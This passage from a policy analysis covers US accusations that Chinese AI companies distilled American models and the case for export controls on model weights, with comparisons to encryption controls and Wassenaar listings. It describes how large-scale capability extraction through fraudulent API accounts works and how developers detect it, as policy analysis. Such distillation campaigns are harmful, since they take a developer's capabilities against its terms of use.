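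American accusations first centered on DeepSeek. According to Just Security, by 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It used account and network data to attribute over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Mint reported in *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* that OpenAI had made similar claims that month, and that the three companies had not responded publicly to Anthropic's accusations.

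These numbers do not measure how much the companies gained. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, DeepSeek would have collected about 300 million tokens. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, almost 50,000 times as many. The benefit could still have been large, because developers use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect. But 300 million tokens are unlikely to convey everything a model like Claude can do.

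The US government then made the accusation itself. In a 23 April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also said the resulting models lack the full capabilities of the American ones, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

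In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, calls distillation the "critical core" of their development, and says the Chinese government likely knew about it. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

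The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind. The error makes the advisory less reliable about what particular models were trained on, but it does not refute the general accusation, which several American developers have made separately.

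China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models, which supports the ministry's point that borrowing goes in both directions. But the developers of those Chinese models invited others to use them by publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic prohibits the distillation it accuses Chinese companies of.

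Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation has become a mainstream industrial practice in China. NDTV published the results in November 2026 under the title *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and does not remove the need for advanced computing power.

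A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side can settle the dispute from public evidence, which does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

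Distilling a model provides less than copying its weights. A company that distills must collect the model's answers and train a model of its own, and it gets selected skills, whereas someone who copies the weights has the whole model within hours and can run it without further training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Mint, said that China was "in effect, stealing the weights" of America's best models, which exaggerates what distillation provides. A control on weights can still limit what a foreign developer gets, though less than it could if distillation did not work.

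Anthropic argues instead that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is a reasonable argument for controlling chips, but it does not support a control on weights, because distillation copies a model's abilities through API access, which BIS deliberately left open in 2025. The government could restrict that access, as Lutnick did for two models in June 2026, but doing so would also cut off ordinary customers.

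The other option is for developers to police their own services. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that they look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm a customer whom the developer wrongly suspected, and the customer might not notice the changes. Developers can take all these steps whether or not weights are on the control list.

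## Earlier controls on software, and what an international list of weights would need

The United States restricted exports of copyable files long before 4E091. Its longest experience is with encryption software, which it regulated as a weapon until 1996 and now lets companies export with little paperwork. In 2020 BIS also restricted exports of a type of AI software for analyzing satellite images.

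### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled it under the United States Munitions List. A department official explained in court papers that foreign intelligence targets could use encryption to keep the US government from reading their communications.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, tested this control with an encryption program he called Snuffle. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* dates his first submission to the State Department to June 1992. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in his case, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), he asked whether he needed a license to publish a paper on the method, the program's source code, and instructions in English for writing such a program. The department said he needed one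 for all three. It dropped its claim over the paper in 1995, after he sued.

Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and Bernstein wrote it partly to make a political point. The regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output that nobody can reverse. Snuffle showed how to build encryption around a hash function, and many hash functions were already public.

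### The transfer to Commerce

President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Control List in November 1996 with *Executive Order 13026* (White House, 1996). In a memorandum explaining the change, the White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the market to the US economy. It also judged that Commerce could control these exports without compromising national security. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, published the details on 30 December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

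The bureau treated encryption more strictly than other software on its list. The usual exclusion for publicly available software did not apply to encryption. Posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads. An author could export printed code freely but needed a license to send the same code on a floppy disk. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, learned that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a license for an electronic copy.

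The government said it controlled encryption software because of what the software does, not because of any ideas it conveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still refers to the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information."

### Source code as speech

Bernstein argued that the licensing requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he needed the government's permission to speak. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

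The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can operate a machine without conveying information to anyone. The judges answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code. They also held that text does not lose constitutional protection merely because it has a function.

The panel also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge a refusal in court. In dissent, Judge T.G. Nelson wrote that most people who export encryption code want to use it and have no interest in any message it contains.

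The majority kept its holding narrow. It wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive," and gave no opinion on object code. The court later withdrew the decision, so its reasoning is useful but it has no force as precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that lasted, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. Courts consider the code's function when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation will reduce them directly. The Sixth Circuit did not apply this test to the encryption rules because Commerce had just changed them. It sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new version.

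### From licenses to reports

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (January 2000) replaced most licensing with a technical review before the first sale and reports afterward. A company could export a product to any nongovernment customer 30 days after submitting it for review, unless the bureau objected. Retail products could also go to government customers. Restrictions on countries such as Iran and North Korea remained.

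Open-source code no longer needed a review. Its author only had to send the bureau a copy of the code or its internet address by the time of export. The bureau also stated that posting code for anyone to download would not count as knowledge of a prohibited export. This removed the risk that an author would be liable because an unknown foreign reader downloaded the code.

Later in 2000 the bureau ended the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped distinguishing between government and private customers there. Poland and Switzerland were among the eight, but BIS left both out of the allied group for weights in 2025.

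The license requirement still exists on paper. Strong encryption software falls under ECCN 5D002 and needs a license for every country except Canada, but License Exception ENC covers most exports. The exporter's duties depend on the form of the software and who can obtain it:

| What the exporter sends | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Published source code using standard methods | Nothing; it is outside the EAR |
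| Published source code using "non-standard cryptography" | An email giving BIS and a government encryption coordinator the code or its location |
| A phone app that meets the mass-market criteria | Classification under ECCN 5D992, which ends the encryption license requirement |
| Unpublished source code that qualifies for License Exception ENC | A classification request and sales reports twice a year |
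| Software that no exception covers | A license, or a standing arrangement for repeated exports |

Until 2021, authors had to send the email for all published encryption source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) limited this requirement to code using non-standard encryption. BIS has not fully updated its advice. Its *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, still online in June 2026, describes the email as a general requirement. BIS's *License Exception ENC* sets the duties for unpublished code.

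### How far the comparison with weights goes

Exports of model weights are hard to police for the same reasons as exports of encryption software. Both are intangible, anyone who holds a copy can make another, and most of the demand is commercial. BIS exempted published weights from its 2025 control from the start. It took authors like Bernstein from 1992 to 2000 to get much the same treatment for published encryption code.

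Model weights cost far more to produce than encryption software like Snuffle. One student wrote Snuffle, and a competent programmer abroad could have written something similar from his paper. Reproducing a model's weights from a paper describing its architecture requires a training run, and few companies can afford one above 10^26 operations. A control on closed weights can therefore withhold something that foreigners cannot easily make themselves, at least until someone publishes a comparable model.

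A large model also has too many weights to print and retype. Bernstein could print his program, and a reader could type it in again, but a model with 10^12 parameters would fill two billion pages at 500 numbers per page. The exemption for printed code made the encryption rules look arbitrary, but a similar exemption for weights would make no practical difference.

Customers also need their own copy of encryption software more than they need their own copy of a model, because a company that sends its private messages to an American server for encryption reveals them to the server's operator. The encryption controls therefore cut sellers off from much of their foreign market, whereas most customers for a model can use it through an API. For this reason, the commercial pressure that helped to end the encryption controls is a poor guide to what would happen with weights.

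The free-speech argument is weaker for weights than for source code. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read. An algorithm sets a model's weights, and nobody can read a trillion of them as an explanation. In this respect, weights are closer to object code, on which the panel gave no opinion. A developer could answer that researchers exchange and study weights, and that publishing them is part of communicating a scientific result.

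That answer would help a developer who wanted to publish a model more than one who wanted to sell a secret copy to a single company in Brazil. If BIS had required a license to publish weights and a court had found them expressive, the Sixth Circuit's requirement that the government show real harm would have been a serious obstacle, because BIS's case in January 2025 rested mostly on forecasts of what future models would do. Better evidence could meet the test, since the Sixth Circuit accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in speech.

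A lighter control on closed weights could also follow the encryption rules of 2000. A developer could submit a model for review before its first export, wait 30 days, and then report which companies received copies. The government would know where the copies were without having to rule on each transfer. But the reviewers would have to be right the first time, because if officials discovered a dangerous ability on day 40, they could stop further exports but not recover the copies already abroad.

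### Software for analyzing satellite images

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a type of AI software for export control five years before it listed model weights. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521 for software that trains a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to find objects in satellite pictures and three-dimensional maps. The rule required a license to export this software to any country except Canada.

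To fall under the entry, software had to be specially designed for this purpose and do four things:

1. It gives the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
2. It adjusts the marked examples to a common scale, color and rotation.
3. It trains the network on images that contain the object and images that do not.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

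BIS defined the software by what it does rather than by how much computation went into it. An exporter could check the four features without training records or benchmark scores. The entry was also easy to avoid, because it didn't cover software without a graphical interface. A general-purpose model that could find vehicles in satellite pictures would not have matched it either. BIS did not list the trained network's weights as a separate item.

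Entry 0D521 belongs to the 0Y521 series, the holding category that a law firm later suggested for models like Anthropic's. A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed an international control on the item. For any further extension, the under secretary in charge of BIS must find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

Within the first year, the United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not have enough time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau therefore extended the listing twice, to 6 January 2023.

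The control on the software almost certainly lapsed on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives it as the day the software would become EAR99 and shows no later extension. A copy of the table checked in June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still included the entry, but it also included an entry for an epoxy with an expiry date in 2016, so BIS evidently leaves expired entries in the table.

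If BIS had put weights in the same series in January 2025, the listing would have expired in January 2026 unless the government had taken a proposal to other countries. 4E091 had no expiry date, so it stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS stopped enforcing it.

### How Wassenaar lists software and technology

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members change its control lists by consensus at an annual meeting, and each member then writes the changes into its own law. The United States has committed to controlling everything on the lists, and much of the Commerce Control List comes from them.

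The Wassenaar Arrangement lists software and technology separately from equipment. It defines software as programs, which are sequences of computer instructions, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Weights do not fit easily into either definition, since they are numbers that a program uses, and the model they belong to may be the final product. BIS avoided the problem by giving AI model parameters their own technology entry. Wassenaar members could do the same, but they would have to agree on it. Otherwise, some might treat weights as software and others as technology.

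Two general notes exempt technology and software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as a restriction. Published weights would therefore probably be exempt from an international entry, much as they were from 4E091.

Members can adjust such exemptions for a particular product. For example, a general note on software also exempts mass-market programs, but in the late 1990s the members removed encryption from that exemption and wrote a separate Cryptography Note, which at first exempted mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They could write a similar note for weights and even use it to control some published models, although members that want to protect open-source development would have reason to object.

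The 64-bit limit was also a numerical threshold that depended on computing power. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit one. As computers became faster, users needed longer keys for the same protection, and regulators had to revise the limit or restrict ordinary products. A threshold based on the number of training operations would also need revision, but better training methods can be a reason to lower it.

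### What the members would have to agree on

The need for consensus would have been the largest obstacle to an entry like 4E091, because Russia is a member and could block it. China is not a member, so an entry would not bind the government with jurisdiction over DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The allied group in 4E091 would have caused another problem. It consisted of the United States, 17 other Wassenaar members, and Taiwan, which does not belong to the arrangement. The remaining 24 members would have had to agree to control an item that BIS would have refused by default to let their companies hold. An international entry would not have resolved the disagreement over access, because members agree on what to list but decide license applications themselves. The United States could have offered wider access in exchange for support, but 4E091 contained no rule for doing so.

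A common entry would also need terms that 42 regulators could apply in the same way. In the arrangement's 2019 revisions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into US law, the members redefined a control on hollow fan blades for jet engines because nobody had specified how empty a blade had to be to count as hollow. 4E091 had a similar gap. It exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, but BIS did not name the benchmarks for comparing them. Under a common entry with the same gap, Germany could exempt a model that Japan controlled, which would give the exporter a reason to send the weights through Germany. The members would have to name the tests and update them, or leave the exemption out.

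They found a simpler solution for body armor. The entry had referred to an American standard, and the 2019 revision let members use equivalent national or international ones. Governments could set rules for storing weights the same way. BIS had required FedRAMP High, which Oracle's Ken Glueck said no foreign facility could meet. An agreement that accepted equivalent standards would let a Japanese data center qualify under Japanese rules, provided the governments trusted each other's inspections.

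Revision could be slow. The members agreed on the 2019 changes that December, and BIS put most of them into effect 15 months later, in March 2021. The pandemic may have contributed to the delay. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would fall by almost three-quarters in 15 months. BIS could have changed its own threshold much faster by issuing another interim final rule.

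An international entry could still give governments information about each other's exports that a national entry could not. Wassenaar members report to one another on transfers of Sensitive List items to non-members. If weights were on that list, the United States could learn that a French developer had sent a model to Brazil, which is not a member, without claiming jurisdiction over the model based on the chips used to train it. The reports would cover only authorized exports, so they would not reveal thefts.

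### Other countries and treaty proposals

No other government appears to have listed model weights by late 2026, and neither has Wassenaar. The European Union added quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its dual-use list in 2025, but not weights. China has restricted exports of certain AI technologies since 2020, including methods for recommending content to individual users. Its entry describes a technology and sets no threshold for the number of operations used in training. It could cover some of the same systems as a weights control, but it was written for a different purpose.

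Governments that cannot get consensus at Wassenaar can coordinate their national lists instead. In September 2024 BIS restricted exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and created a license exception for exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. A similar arrangement for weights would need to include only the countries where developers train the largest closed models. It could begin sooner than a Wassenaar entry and without Russia's agreement. But a country outside the arrangement could still let its developers sell closed weights to anyone.

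Treaty proposals have focused more on training than on exports. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. Like BIS, they set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training, but they applied them to the training itself rather than to exports. Governments would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how they are used, and would also prohibit some research.

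This approach avoids several problems of a weights list. Inspectors can look for a large data center more easily than for a file, and they do not have to decide whether a transfer is an export. It would also restrict developers that publish their models, whom 4E091 did not restrict. But it would be much more intrusive, since governments would have to monitor domestic computing and agree to stop work that 4E091 allowed. A limit on new training would not restrict transfers of existing models, so governments that feared those models would still need a separate rule for the weights.
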